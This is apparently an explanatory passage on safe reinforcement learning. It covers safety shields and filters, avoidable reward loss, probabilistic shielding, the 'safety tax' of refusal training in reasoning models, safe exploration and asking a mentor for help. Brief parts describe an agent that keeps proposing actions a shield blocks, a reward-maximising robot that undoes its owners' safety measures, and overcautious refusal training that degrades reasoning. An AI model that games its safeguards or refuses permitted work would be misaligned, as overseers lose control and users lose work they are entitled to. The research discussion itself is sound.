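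A human benchmark also varies by city. The human rate is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 2.49 in Los Angeles, so a car with a rate of 3 would be safer than a human driver in San Francisco but more dangerous than one in Los Angeles. An average can hide differences between types of crash as well. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes.

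### Do protected people take more risks?

Safety equipment may lose some of its benefit if people who feel protected behave more dangerously, an effect known as risk compensation. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that US car safety rules had not reduced road deaths overall. In his analysis, fewer occupants died in each crash, but drivers took more risks and more pedestrians died.

Gamble and Walker (2016) found a similar effect in the laboratory. They asked 80 adults to inflate a balloon on a screen for points, which the players lost if it burst. Some wore a bicycle helmet and others a baseball cap, supposedly to hold an eye tracker. The helmet wearers took more risks, even though the helmet could not protect them from losing points.

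Most evidence from the road is against risk compensation. Cohen and Einav (2003) studied seat-belt laws in US states and found that greater belt use reduced deaths among car occupants, with no significant sign of more dangerous driving. Esmaeilikia and colleagues (2019) reviewed 23 studies of bicycle helmets and risky behaviour. Eighteen did not support risk compensation, three had mixed results and two supported it.

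Compensation would also have to be large to cancel the benefit. If a helmet prevents 40% of serious injuries in crashes, its wearers would have to crash about 67% more often to lose that benefit. People probably do compensate in some situations, but the evidence on belts and helmets gives little reason to expect that they undo the whole benefit.

A reward-maximising agent can undo nearly all of the safety benefit of protective equipment. Suppose the owners fit the robot with camouflage that halves the chance of capture at every crossing. If it kept to the route through RoomC and RoomE, it would return from 89% of its missions instead of 78%. But the required success rate is still 75%, and a tour of all four guarded rooms now succeeds 79% of the time. The best policy is therefore to fetch every flag, which raises the expected reward from 4.50 to 6.33 points, and the owners lose almost as many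 robots as before. For the camouflage to bring more robots home, the owners have to raise the required success rate when they fit it.

An agent trained behind a shield that replaces unsafe actions may also keep proposing them because they never end badly, like the cart that learns to accelerate too near the end of its track. A cyclist who takes a corner too fast in a helmet still gets bruised, which discourages a second attempt, whereas a perfect shield prevents any harm that could discourage the agent. The designer can't detect this problem from the accident record while the shield is working. The designer can look for it by counting how often the shield steps in, or by switching the shield off in a simulator and comparing the agent's crashes with those of an agent that learned without one.

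## Whether enforcing safety gives up more reward than it must

A shield that keeps an agent out of danger usually lowers its reward, but safety may account for only part of the loss. For example, the cart with a top speed of 2 starts at rest at position 0 on the track that ends after position 5. It earns 1 point for each position it advances if it is still on the track at the end of the step, and the discount factor is 0.9.

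| Rule | Speeds in the best run | Return |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 2, 2, then off the end | 4.42 |
| Never leave the track | 1, 2, 1, 1, then stop | 4.34 |
| Never exceed a speed of 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, then stop | 4.10 |

The rule against leaving the track lowers the cart's best possible reward by 0.08 points, which is the cost of safety. Enforcing the rule with a speed limit of 1 loses another 0.24 points, three times as much, and this loss is avoidable.

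### How enforcement wastes reward

The speed limit wastes reward because it bans safe actions. At position 1 and speed 1, for example, the cart could accelerate and still stop in time. Designers often accept such bans because they need a check that is simple to compute. Krasowski and colleagues point out that a program can verify only some of the safe actions. To do this quickly, it usually relies on a coarse model that covers everything the real system could do and some things it couldn't. The coarser the model, the more safe actions the program rejects, and in the extreme it may allow a car only to stand at the side of the road forever.

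A filter has to consider every possible outcome to enforce a rule without exceptions, but an agent that also plans for the worst-case reward gives up gains that involve no danger. Heger's worst-case version of Q-learning did this when it skipped the unguarded flag D. Oh and colleagues consider every possible outcome when judging safety, but only the average when judging reward.

A filter can also give up reward unnecessarily through the action it substitutes. If the proposed action at position 3 and speed 1 is to accelerate, the filter must replace it. Holding the speed is worth 1.90 points: 1 for reaching position 4 and 0.9 for reaching position 5 a step later. Braking is worth only 1.71 because the cart stops and then has to speed up again.

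Finally, an agent may keep proposing actions that the filter blocks. Suppose Mason's robot learned without a filter to fetch every flag. Its owners then add a filter that blocks any move that risks capture and makes the robot stand still instead. The robot takes flag D, goes to HallB and tries to enter RoomC. It stays in HallB forever, proposing the same move at every step, and earns 1 point, half of what the best safe policy earns. Control engineers have seen a related problem called chattering, in which a filter repeatedly overrides a controller designed without accounting for it and the system oscillates.

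### A filter that wastes nothing

Oh and colleagues proved that an agent can, at least in principle, enforce safety without giving up more reward than it must. They start from a safety-critical MDP, in which the agent maximises its expected discounted return and must, with probability 1, never enter a failure state. If the agent starts in the safe set, a policy meets this constraint exactly when it takes only safe actions.

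A perfect filter φ receives the state and the proposed action, and returns the action to carry out. It satisfies two conditions in every state *s* of the safe set:

$$\phi(s,a) \in A_{\text{safe}}(s) \;\text{ for every } a, \qquad \phi(s,a) = a \;\text{ if } a \in A_{\text{safe}}(s)$$

The filter therefore intervenes only when the proposed action could take the agent out of the safe set. The speed limit meets the first condition but not the second, because it changes some safe actions.

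The filtered MDP treats the filter as part of the environment. If the agent proposes *a*, the next state and the reward are those that φ(*s*, *a*) would produce:

$$T_\phi(s' \mid s,a) = T(s' \mid s, \phi(s,a)), \qquad r_\phi(s,a) = r(s, \phi(s,a))$$

This MDP has no constraint, so any ordinary learning algorithm can run in it. The agent may propose any action, and every action it carries out is safe.

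The main step of the proof compares the best value available in each state of the two problems. In the filtered MDP the agent maximises over all proposals, and in the safety-critical MDP it maximises over safe actions only. For any estimate *V* of the values of the next states, the two maxima are equal:

$$\max_{a \in A}\Big\{ r_\phi(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T_\phi(s' \mid s,a) V(s') \Big\} = \max_{a \in A_{\text{safe}}(s)}\Big\{ r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a) V(s') \Big\}$$

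The cart at position 3 and speed 1 shows why. Suppose the filter replaces acceleration with braking:

| Proposed action | Action carried out | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Brake | Brake | 1.71 |
| Hold | Hold | 1.90 |
| Accelerate | Brake | 1.71 |

Filtering adds a duplicate of braking to the list of safe actions, which cannot change the maximum. It also doesn't remove any safe action, because the agent can still propose each one directly.

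Both sides of the equation define the same rule for updating *V*. With a discount factor below 1, each update brings any two estimates closer together, so only one set of values satisfies the rule, and the two problems have the same optimal values. A policy also earns the same return in the filtered MDP as in the real environment with the filter attached. An optimal policy in the filtered MDP, run through the same filter, therefore earns the same return as the best safe policy. A policy that falls short of the optimum by ε in training falls short of the best safe policy by at most ε.

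The choice of fallback doesn't affect this result. Braking at (3,1) loses 0.19 points, but a trained agent avoids the loss by proposing to hold its speed. Similarly, the robot stuck outside RoomC heads for the goal if it trains with the filter in place, because it learns that trying to enter the room earns nothing.

Oh and colleagues say their theorem corrects the misconception that enforcing safety inevitably limits performance. The correction holds if "performance" means return relative to the best safe policy. The cart's return rises to 4.34, still below the 4.42 of the cart that runs off the track. By the theorem, the avoidable loss can be removed, but a safe policy must still give up the remaining reward.

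### What the theorem assumes

The demanding assumption is that a perfect filter exists and that the designer has it. If a filter is valid but too strict, the same proof shows only that the agent can reach the best policy the filter allows. For the speed-limited cart, that policy earns 4.10 points. If the filter is too permissive, the safety guarantee fails. Oh and colleagues therefore recommend the most permissive safe filter available.

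Every training episode must also start in the safe set, rewards must be bounded, and neither the environment nor the filter may change over time. The theorem therefore does not cover Anderson and colleagues' shield, whose region changes as the agent learns. The same filter must stay in place after training.

The learning algorithm must also converge. Oh and colleagues show that existing convergence proofs carry over to the filtered MDP if their conditions still hold there, such as the condition that the algorithm tries the relevant actions often enough. Q-learning with a table has such a proof. The neural-network algorithms that engineers use for robots generally don't, so they may not reach the best safe policy even with a perfect filter.

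### Tests with a simulated car

Oh and colleagues tested the idea with a car in Safety Gymnasium, a standard collection of simulated tasks. In the Goal task, the car earns reward for approaching and reaching a target while avoiding four pillars and a surrounding wall. In the Circle task, it earns reward for driving fast near the edge of a circle without crossing a wall. Each method trained for 100,000 steps on Goal and 150,000 on Circle, with five random seeds for each task.

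They trained the car with soft actor-critic (SAC), a common learning algorithm, and one of two safety filters. The rollout-based filter simulates each proposed action before allowing it, while the value-based filter relies on a network's safety estimate. For comparison, they also ran SAC without a filter, ending the episode at any violation, and constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which keeps expected cost within a set limit.

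Only the rollout-based filter prevented every violation, but the value-based filter allowed fewer than either comparison method. On Goal, both filters matched or exceeded the return of unfiltered SAC, and CPO caught up only after much longer training. On Circle, the car with the rollout-based filter earned the highest return, and CPO remained below it even after converging.

A filtered agent cannot beat the best unrestricted policy, so its higher return on Circle means the other methods had not fully learned the task. The results show that good filters need not lower return in practice, but they don't measure how much return a filter gives up unnecessarily, because nobody knows the return of the best safe policy on these tasks. The team also chose the value-based filter's threshold by trying several and keeping the one with the highest return and fewest violations, which probably overstates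 its performance. The step counts also omit two million steps spent training the safety policy.

Filtering sped up learning on Circle, probably because of the layout. The reward pushes the car to drive fast close to a wall, so a car without a filter often crashes, and each crash ends the episode. When the filter prevents a crash, the car can spend the rest of the episode practising useful driving. On Goal, the direct route to the target is often clear, so the filter prevents fewer crashes and saves less time.

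The effect can also be the opposite, as it was with Mason's hand-washing system. Krasowski and colleagues note that an unrestricted agent sometimes learns more about how its environment behaves by trying unsafe actions.

### How much the method of enforcement matters

An older benchmark shows how much return can depend on what a safeguard does with an unsafe proposed action. Krasowski and colleagues trained a simulated quadrotor to hover, using the same safe set throughout and ten random seeds for each combination of learning algorithm and safeguard. The table gives the trained policies' average return in test flights, where values closer to zero are better. PPO and TD3, like SAC, are standard algorithms for training neural-network policies.

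| Algorithm | No safeguard | Nearest safe action | Random safe action | Random safe action, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous actions | −0.86 | −0.31 | −0.39 | −0.28 |
| PPO, discrete actions | −0.11 | −0.34 | −0.13 | −0.11 |
| TD3 | −0.90 | −0.25 | −0.19 | −0.21 |
| SAC | −0.88 | −0.20 | −0.15 | −0.15 |

Without a safeguard, the three continuous-action policies had violation rates of 0.94 to 0.96 and poor returns. The safeguards prevented all violations and made these policies better at hovering.

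PPO with discrete actions gives the clearest sign of avoidable loss. Without a safeguard, it scored −0.11 and had no violations in the test flights. With the nearest-safe-action safeguard, it scored −0.34. If the policy trained without a safeguard is safe, the best safe policy scores at least −0.11, so PPO lost at least 0.23 through the way it learned under the safeguard. The test flights don't prove that the policy is safe, but the absence of violations makes this explanation likely.

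Substituting a random safe action did better than substituting the nearest one in three of the four rows, although the nearest sounds like the least intrusive choice. One reason is that the nearest safe action lies on the edge of what is permitted. Krasowski and colleagues found that choosing it often left few safe actions for the next step, so after several unsafe proposals the quadrotor had hardly any safe actions to choose from.

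*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) describes another problem, action aliasing. Suppose an agent may drive a car at any speed up to 1. If it proposes 1.1 or 2, the safeguard sets the speed to 1 and the reward is the same. An algorithm that improves a policy by following small differences in reward therefore can't learn that 1.1 was closer to a permitted speed. One remedy adds a penalty that grows with the distance between the proposed and executed actions. Another includes the safeguard's correction when calculating how to change the policy.

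Krasowski and colleagues used a simpler penalty, a fixed deduction whenever the filter intervened. It gave the best returns and the fewest interventions on average over five learning algorithms. With a perfect filter, such a penalty leaves the best behaviour unchanged, because the agent can avoid the deduction by proposing the safe action itself. The penalty only discourages the agent from relying on the filter. The team warned that other tasks might need more careful tuning.

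Their version of masking, which lets the agent choose only from safe actions, shows the effect of approximating the safe set coarsely. For continuous actions, the permitted set had to be a box with the same centre as the full set of actions, which could exclude many safe actions. With this mask, TD3 scored −0.16, its best result, but PPO scored −0.43, its worst result with any safeguard in the table.

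*GUARDIAN* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) separates a learner trained to maximise reward from a guard that replaces forbidden actions with the nearest permitted ones. On 26 Atari games, with 100,000 steps per game, the system reached a normalised mean score of 3.02, 45% above earlier methods that combine recorded data with new experience. The system also changed how training mixed and sampled the two kinds of data, so the guard may not account for all of the improvement.

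Cai and colleagues also proved that value learning converges when it considers only permitted actions. Their result is narrower than that of Oh and colleagues because it takes the list of permitted actions as given. If the list came from checking only the next step, the cart could reach position 5 at speed 2, where no action is permitted. Convergence therefore doesn't establish that the agent approaches the best safe policy unless the list also matches the full safe set.

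### Avoiding waste when some risk is acceptable

A shield can give up reward unnecessarily even when it tracks risk exactly. Mason's robot is allowed to fail in a quarter of its missions. When it returns to HallB with flags C, D, E and F, it has a risk budget of 0.039 left. A trip to RoomB and back has a risk of 0.0975, so a shield that checks each action against the budget forbids it. The robot goes straight home and misses the 0.27 points that the best safe policy gains by making the trip with a probability of 0.402.

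Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, designed a shield that can keep those 0.27 points. They add the remaining risk allowance *q* to the state. At each step, the agent chooses a probability *x*ₐ for each action *a*, and an allowance α(*s*′) for each state *s*′ that might come next. Its choices must satisfy

$$\sum_a x_a \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,\alpha(s') \le q, \qquad \alpha(s') \ge \beta(s')$$

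where β(*s*′) is the lowest risk of failure that any policy can achieve from *s*′. The average of the next allowances may not exceed the present one, and no state may get an allowance too small to meet. A run starts with an allowance equal to the risk threshold.

For the robot, a mission can count as a failure if a camera catches the robot or it misses a generous deadline for reaching the goal. The lowest risk is then 1 after capture, 0.05 in RoomB, because the robot still has to get out, and 0 on the way home. Drawing the lot in HallB requires an average allowance of

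$$0.402\,(0.05 \times 1 + 0.95 \times 0.05) + 0.598 \times 0 \approx 0.039$$

This is what the robot has left, so the shield permits the lot. It would not permit a certain trip to RoomB.

The allowance can rise or fall during a run, but its expected value never increases, and it equals 1 whenever the agent has failed. The probability of failure therefore can't exceed the initial allowance. This proof holds for every policy the agent tries, including random ones early in training.

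The shield also doesn't exclude the best policy. If a policy meets the risk threshold, its remaining risk from each possible next state can serve as that state's allowance. These allowances satisfy both conditions, so the shield lets the agent follow the policy. The allowance also records how much of the permitted risk remains, which is the memory an agent needs to plan step by step.

This argument requires exact values of β, but computers usually only approximate them. The common method approaches β from below, which is dangerous because the shield's risk bound could then be lower than any policy can achieve. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues instead use an upper bound, which keeps the guarantee but may exclude some good policies. They prove that the resulting loss of reward shrinks to zero as the bound approaches β, provided that some policy has a risk strictly below the threshold. If the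 safest policy's risk equals the threshold, even a tiny overestimate could make the problem appear impossible.

The shield was tested on six simulated problems, including a Pac-Man game with more than 100,000 states, with risk limits between 0.1% and 5%. The agent stayed within the limit throughout training on all six. On the four grid problems, its average return reached or nearly reached 1, the highest possible, so little avoidable loss remained there.

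CPO and another budget-based method also appeared to learn the constraints, but neither earned a good reward on every problem. The shielded agent learned slightly more slowly than an unshielded one in most of the problems, and much more slowly in two bridge-crossing problems. There, the unshielded agent headed straight for the far side, while the shielded agent had to find a longer route that kept the risk of falling into lava low enough. Using the shield also requires knowing the probabilities that affect safety, but not those that affect only reward.

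### When safety training changes the model itself

A filter blocks actions without changing the agent's skills. Safety training changes a language model's parameters, so teaching the model to refuse one kind of request can affect its answers to all other requests.

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured this effect on reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer. Their main model was s1.1-32B, a general-purpose model with extra training in reasoning. They trained it further on 1,000 harmful questions, using one of two datasets. SafeChain pairs the questions with long reasoning and a refusal, while DirectRefusal, which the team made, pairs them with a short, fixed thought and an immediate refusal.

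| Model | Average accuracy on three reasoning tests | Harmful answers to harmful questions |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.76% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.40% | 60.4% |
| After SafeChain | 56.31% | 30.8% |
| After DirectRefusal | 32.49% | 0.8% |

Ten minutes of DirectRefusal training on eight GPUs almost eliminated the model's harmful answers, but it also cut accuracy nearly in half, to below its level before reasoning training. A likely reason for the drop is that the model learned to keep its reasoning short on every question.

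The researchers concluded that a trade-off between safety and reasoning seems unavoidable when a model is trained for one after the other. In the terms used for the robot, however, almost all of this loss is avoidable. The tests are mathematics and science questions, and safety doesn't require a model to answer them worse. The best safe policy would refuse the harmful questions and solve the rest as well as before. A small loss might be unavoidable if a model of a given size can't learn both skills fully, but the experiment doesn't show that this limit was reached.

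Results from two other models also suggest waste. SafeChain lowered LIMO-32B's accuracy on a graduate-level science test from 49.49% to 41.41%, while the model's share of harmful answers rose from 29.5% to 30.5%. A version of DeepSeek's R1 model lost only about 1 point of accuracy with SafeChain, and its share of harmful answers fell from 50.7% to 42.1%. Huang and colleagues suggested that this loss was small because a closely related model wrote SafeChain's examples, so the examples resembled what the R1 model would have written itself.

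*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists several later attempts to reduce the safety tax. R1-ACT uses examples that activate safety knowledge the model already has, and RPSA freezes the parameters that matter most for reasoning. Another team got a better trade-off from safety examples with shorter reasoning. Since DirectRefusal's examples were also short, length alone can't explain how much a model loses. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) concluded that earlier remedies reduced the tax but left a slight drawback.

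Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, report removing it. They define the tax as the drop in average reasoning score from the original model, or zero if the score doesn't drop. Their method trains on safety and reasoning examples together. At each step, it calculates one change to the parameters that would improve safety, *g*ₛ, and another that would improve reasoning, *g*ᵣ. If the two conflict, it removes the part of the safety change that works against reasoning:

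$$\tilde{g}_s = g_s - \frac{\min(0,\; g_s \cdot g_r)}{\lVert g_r \rVert^2}\, g_r$$

For example, if *g*ᵣ is (0, 1) and *g*ₛ is (1, −0.5), the corrected safety change is (1, 0). The correction removes only the component that opposed reasoning.

Sun and colleagues report better safety than earlier methods and fewer refusals of harmless requests, without a loss of general reasoning ability, on models with 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters. This is good evidence that most of the tax was avoidable. The mathematical guarantee is weaker because it ignores effects proportional to the square of the step size, which can add up over many steps. Their definition can also hide a loss. If extra reasoning practice adds 5 points and safety training removes 3, the final score is 2 points higher, so the tax counts as zero.

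The correction makes the smallest change that satisfies a condition, as does a safeguard that gives up reward for safety by substituting the nearest safe action. But the correction gives up safety to protect reasoning. When the changes for safety and reasoning point in nearly opposite directions, the correction removes most of the safety change. Sun and colleagues reduce this problem by training on the reasoning examples that conflict least with safety.

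## The cost of staying safe while learning

A filter computed in advance can prevent every violation during training because somebody has already worked out which actions are dangerous. An agent that has to find this out for itself will commit violations, earn less reward or take longer to learn.

### Two unmarked doors

Suppose a robot stands in a hall with two identical doors. If it goes through one, it earns a point at every step forever, but if it goes through the other, it falls down a lift shaft and is destroyed. It can also stay in the hall and earn nothing. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) uses a similar example, the "Heaven or Hell" problem, to show that no learner can guarantee a high reward without further assumptions.

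Let *l* be the probability that the robot opens the left door first, and *r* the probability that it opens the right door first. Nothing in the hall shows which door is fatal, so *l* and *r* are the same in both cases:

| Fatal door | Chance of destruction | Chance of finding the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Left | *l* | *r* |
| Right | *r* | *l* |

In the worse case, the chance of destruction is at least (*l* + *r*)/2 and the chance of finding the reward is at most (*l* + *r*)/2. A robot that is sure to open a door therefore has at least an even chance of destruction in one of the two cases, and the only way to be sure of surviving in both is never to open either door. A better algorithm can't change this, because the hall doesn't contain the information it would need.

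Mason's robot has a milder form of this problem at every guarded doorway. To compare the three places where it can cross into RoomB, it might try each one 100 times. The camera would catch it about 30 times, compared with about 15 if it made all 300 crossings at the best-hidden spot. In a real building, the owners would therefore lose about 15 more robots.

### What learners assume instead

Plaut and colleagues describe three ways around the problem. Most theorists assume that the agent can recover from every error, for example because each training episode starts afresh. This assumption suits games and simulators, but not tasks in which a crash cannot be undone. The other two approaches are to give the agent prior knowledge and to let it ask for help.

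The remaining assumptions each add something at the two doors:

| Assumption | What it adds | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| A known safe policy | The robot can wait in the hall | Waiting reveals nothing about the doors |
| Bounds on the dynamics | The robot knows that opening a door slightly cannot make it fall | The real door may behave differently |
| Smoothness | Conditions near a door are evidence of what lies behind it | The danger may begin abruptly |
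| A helper | Somebody who knows the building can point to the right door | The helper may be wrong or absent |

Suppose the robot can withstand 60°C, and smoothness means that the temperature changes by at most 5°C per metre. If the robot measures 30°C, it can safely advance 6 metres. If it then measures 45°C, it can advance another 3. Each measurement extends the area known to be safe, but a fire behind an insulated door would break the assumption.

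Most methods combine several of these assumptions. Yu and colleagues give the learner a policy whose expected cost is known to be strictly below the budget. *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints* (Shi, Liang and Shroff, 2023) also gives the learner a list of the states that each action could lead to, but not their probabilities. The learner never tries an action if the list wrongly includes an unsafe state for it, even though that action may be the best one, and it may enter an unsafe state that the list omits.

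### Optimistic about reward, pessimistic about cost

The main mechanism for learning safely keeps a set *M*ₖ of all the models that the evidence has not ruled out before episode *k*. The learner then chooses a policy by judging reward and cost with different models from that set:

$$\pi_k \in \arg\max_{\pi}\; \max_{f \in M_k} V_r^{\pi}(f) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_{f \in M_k} V_c^{\pi}(f) \le d$$

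Here *V*ᵣ and *V*<sub>c</sub> are the expected reward and cost under model *f*, and *d* is the cost budget. The learner assumes the best about reward, so it explores where reward might be high. If the reward there is lower than expected, it rules out the models that overestimated it. The learner assumes the worst about cost, so it runs only policies that stay within budget under every remaining model. If the true model is in the set, every policy it runs is within budget.

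Yu and colleagues apply the pessimism to their estimate of each action's cost. To the average cost observed so far, they add one margin for noise in the observations and another for uncertainty about where the action leads. Both margins shrink as the learner gathers data. If they are too large, the learner rejects good policies, and if they are too small, it may exceed the budget.

The robot's owners can use the same idea with their upper estimate of 0.11 for the risk per crossing at RoomB and RoomC. This allows a trip to either room but not to both. The robot may visit both on one trip once the upper estimate at each doorway falls below 0.069. If the true risk is 0.05, this takes roughly 485 crossings at each doorway. The cameras catch about 24 robots at each doorway during those crossings, although no trip exceeds the risk limit.

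A robot that pursues only reward may never gather this evidence. If flag B is worth slightly more than flag C, a robot that always makes the most rewarding permitted trip goes only to RoomB. The upper estimate for RoomC then stays at 0.11. With that estimate, the robot could visit both rooms only if the risk at RoomB were below 0.027, which it isn't.

As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ActSafe*, therefore divide training into two stages. In the first, the agent runs the approved policies whose results its model is least able to predict. In the second, it pursues reward. A new policy π joins the approved set if some approved policy π′ satisfies

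$$P_n(\pi') + D(\pi,\pi') \le d$$

*P*ₙ(π′) is the highest expected cost of π′ under any plausible model, and *D* is an upper limit on the difference between the two policies' costs. The limit comes from the smoothness assumption, so the set grows outwards from policies the designer already knew to be safe.

Calculating the worst case over every plausible model is usually too hard, so programs approximate it. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) draws a finite number of models at random and requires the policy to be safe in all of them. The safety guarantee holds only if at least one sampled model is close to the truth. If each sample had a 1% chance of being close, 299 samples would give a 95% chance that at least one is close. In practice, far fewer samples gave the team safe policies, but its proof does not cover such small numbers.

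Their agent also has no separate exploration stage. It pursues reward as long as its route will yield enough new information, and otherwise has to choose a more informative route. It therefore gives up less reward early in training than ActSafe does.

### Regret and the value of slack

Theorists call the avoidable loss added up over training regret. For *K* episodes it is

$$\text{Regret}(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(V^{*}_{\text{safe}} - V^{\pi_k}\right)$$

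If regret grows more slowly than *K*, the average loss per episode approaches zero.

Yu and colleagues proved that, with high probability, their algorithm DOPE+ stays within budget in every episode and has a regret of at most

$$\tilde{O}\left(\frac{H^{2.5}\sqrt{S^2AK}}{\bar{C}-\bar{C}_b}\right)$$

- *H* is the number of steps in an episode.
- *S* and *A* are the numbers of states and actions.
- *C̄* is the cost budget, and *C̄*<sub>b</sub> is the expected cost of the safe policy known at the start. Their difference is the slack.
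- *Õ* means that the formula leaves out constant and logarithmic factors.

"Within budget" refers to expected cost, so an individual episode can still end in an accident.

Even without a safety requirement, no algorithm can guarantee a regret below the order of *H*<sup>1.5</sup>√(*SAK*). The bound for DOPE+ is larger by a factor of √*S* × *H*/(*C̄* − *C̄*<sub>b</sub>). The √*S* doesn't involve the safety requirement, and a better algorithm or proof might remove it. The other factor, *H*/(*C̄* − *C̄*<sub>b</sub>), comes from forbidding violations.

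A simple calculation suggests where that part comes from. Suppose the learner knows nothing about a new policy, which could cost as much as 1 at every step, or *H* in total. It can still run the new policy with a small probability *w* and the known safe policy otherwise, provided that

$$(1-w)\,\bar{C}_b + wH \le \bar{C}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad w \le \frac{\bar{C}-\bar{C}_b}{H-\bar{C}_b}$$

With 20 steps, a budget of 2 and a known policy that costs 1, the learner can try something new in about 5% of episodes. If the known policy costs 1.9, it can do so in only about 0.6%.

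This change cuts the slack in the regret bound from 1 to 0.1, which multiplies the bound by ten. Because the average loss shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of episodes, the learner needs 100 times as many episodes for the same guarantee. A more cautious starting policy may therefore save a great deal of training, even if it earns very little reward.

The slack between the limit and the risk of the target policy also matters. The trip to RoomB and RoomC has a true risk of 18.5%. If the owners lowered their limit from 25% to 21%, the robot would need about 3,500 crossings at each doorway, instead of 485, to show that the trip was acceptable. About 175 robots would be caught at each doorway during those crossings.

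Some of this dependence is unavoidable. Shi and colleagues study learners that must satisfy a constraint at every step. Their upper bound on regret is proportional to 1/Δ<sub>c</sub>, where Δ<sub>c</sub> is a parameter related to safety. They also prove that no algorithm can guarantee regret below the order of *H*/Δ<sub>c</sub>². This lower bound quadruples when Δ<sub>c</sub> is halved, but it does not grow with the number of episodes. The results therefore leave open whether safety must slow learning throughout or only add a large amount of regret at the start.

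### Never going where there is no way back

An agent might also protect itself from unknown dangers by following a policy that is ergodic in Moldovan and Abbeel's (2012) sense, meaning that the agent can always get back to the states it visits. They also allow a looser version, in which the agent need only be able to return with a probability the user chooses. For example, a robot that must be able to return with a probability of 0.9 could visit RoomB, but could not go through RoomC to RoomE.

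Mason notes that enforcing this constraint exactly is NP-hard, which in practice limits it to small problems. Approximations are faster but can earn less reward. Mason also objects that an unrecoverable state need not be unsafe. In the example of the two doors, the robot can't return from the good room either, so a rule against irreversible steps forbids both doors.

An ergodic policy can also be unsafe. An ambulance that knocks down a pedestrian can still drive back to its station, so its policy may count as ergodic if the model doesn't record the injury. Mason's claim that an ergodic policy guarantees safe behaviour is therefore too strong. A more useful rule is that the agent must always be able to reach some region known to be safe, whether or not it can return to where it was.

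### Agents that have to try everything

Some theorists want a learner that eventually acts optimally in any environment. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved that exploration will destroy or incapacitate such an agent. They call an agent strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment ν whose probabilities a computer could calculate,

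$$\lim_{t \to \infty}\big[V^{*}_{\nu}(h_{<t}) - V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t})\big] = 0 \quad \text{with probability 1}$$

where *h*<sub><*t*</sub> is everything that has happened before time *t*. This asks for less than low regret, because it compares the agent only with the best policy from its present position. A robot at the bottom of the lift shaft satisfies it, since no policy could earn more from there.

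The theorem also needs the "No Heaven Assumption", that the true environment offers no way to earn close to the maximum reward for ever. With probability 1, any event then either happens or becomes inaccessible. An event is inaccessible if, after some point, the agent never again has a recurring, recognisable opportunity to cause it with at least some fixed probability. Cohen and colleagues call an agent incapacitated if its own destruction has become inaccessible to it.

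For the proof, suppose the agent has tried some course of action 50 times and then gives it up. Some possible environment matches everything the agent has seen, but in it the 51st attempt brings the maximum reward forever. The agent must become optimal there too, so it can't stop at 50 attempts, or at any other number. If each attempt has at least some fixed probability of destroying the agent, one of them will eventually do so with probability 1.

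The result is a strong argument against demanding optimality in every environment, but it doesn't rule out learning safely with a more modest aim. Cohen and colleagues describe an agent that weights possible environments by how likely it thinks they are. One action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives nothing until some unknown time, which may never come, and 1 from then on. Trying the uncertain action once at the start has an expected value of 0.5875, so the agent should explore. If it tries again at step 100 and fails, a further attempt is worth at most 0.455, so it should stop, even though it may miss the higher reward.

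A robot that permanently fenced off every lift shaft might count as "incapacitated" in this sense, even though its owners would welcome the fences. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that an event can become inaccessible for reasons that have little to do with real incapacity.

### Asking a mentor

Cohen and colleagues' remedy is an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. The more it expects to learn from watching the mentor act, the more likely it is to hand over control. In the long run, it performs at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it hands over control falls to zero.

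In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study how rarely an agent can ask for help. They call any irreparable harm a catastrophe. Because small risks accumulate, they judge the agent by its total risk instead of its average risk. They multiply the probabilities of avoiding catastrophe at each step to get the overall probability of avoiding it.

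They first prove that, in general, an agent must either keep asking at a constant rate or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if its mentor never would. The agent can ask less often if two further conditions hold. The mentor's policy must belong to a class that an ordinary learner could learn if mistakes were harmless. Advice must also carry over between similar situations:

$$\big|\mu(x,\pi^m(x)) - \mu(x,\pi^m(x'))\big| \le L\,\lVert x - x'\rVert$$

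where μ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe, πᵐ is the mentor's policy, *x* is the present situation and *x*′ is one in which the mentor has given advice. The more alike the two situations are, the less the agent risks by reusing the advice. It asks when nothing it has seen is similar enough. Under these conditions, both the share of steps on which it asks and its extra risk of catastrophe compared with the mentor approach zero.

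The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues extends this result to agents that also have to earn reward, in environments with infinitely many states and no restarts. It compares the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point. An agent that goes through the wrong door therefore keeps accumulating regret, whereas under Cohen and colleagues' definition the mistake would not count against it.

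The number of questions an agent asks can keep growing even as their share of its steps shrinks toward zero. If the number grew with the square root of time, for example, the agent would ask 1,000 questions in its first million steps and 10,000 in its first hundred million. Learning can also be extremely slow. The regret bound grows with time as *T*<sup>(2*n*+1)/(2*n*+2)</sup>, where *n* is the number of dimensions in which the agent compares situations. Halving the bound on average regret takes 16 times as many steps with one dimension and about four million times as many with ten. The theorem shows that an agent can become self-sufficient without a catastrophe, but it doesn't guarantee that this will happen within a useful time.

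The agent is also limited by its mentor. An agent that matches an overly cautious mentor incurs an avoidable loss, and if the mentor doesn't know which door is fatal, asking is no better than guessing.

### When the model is wrong

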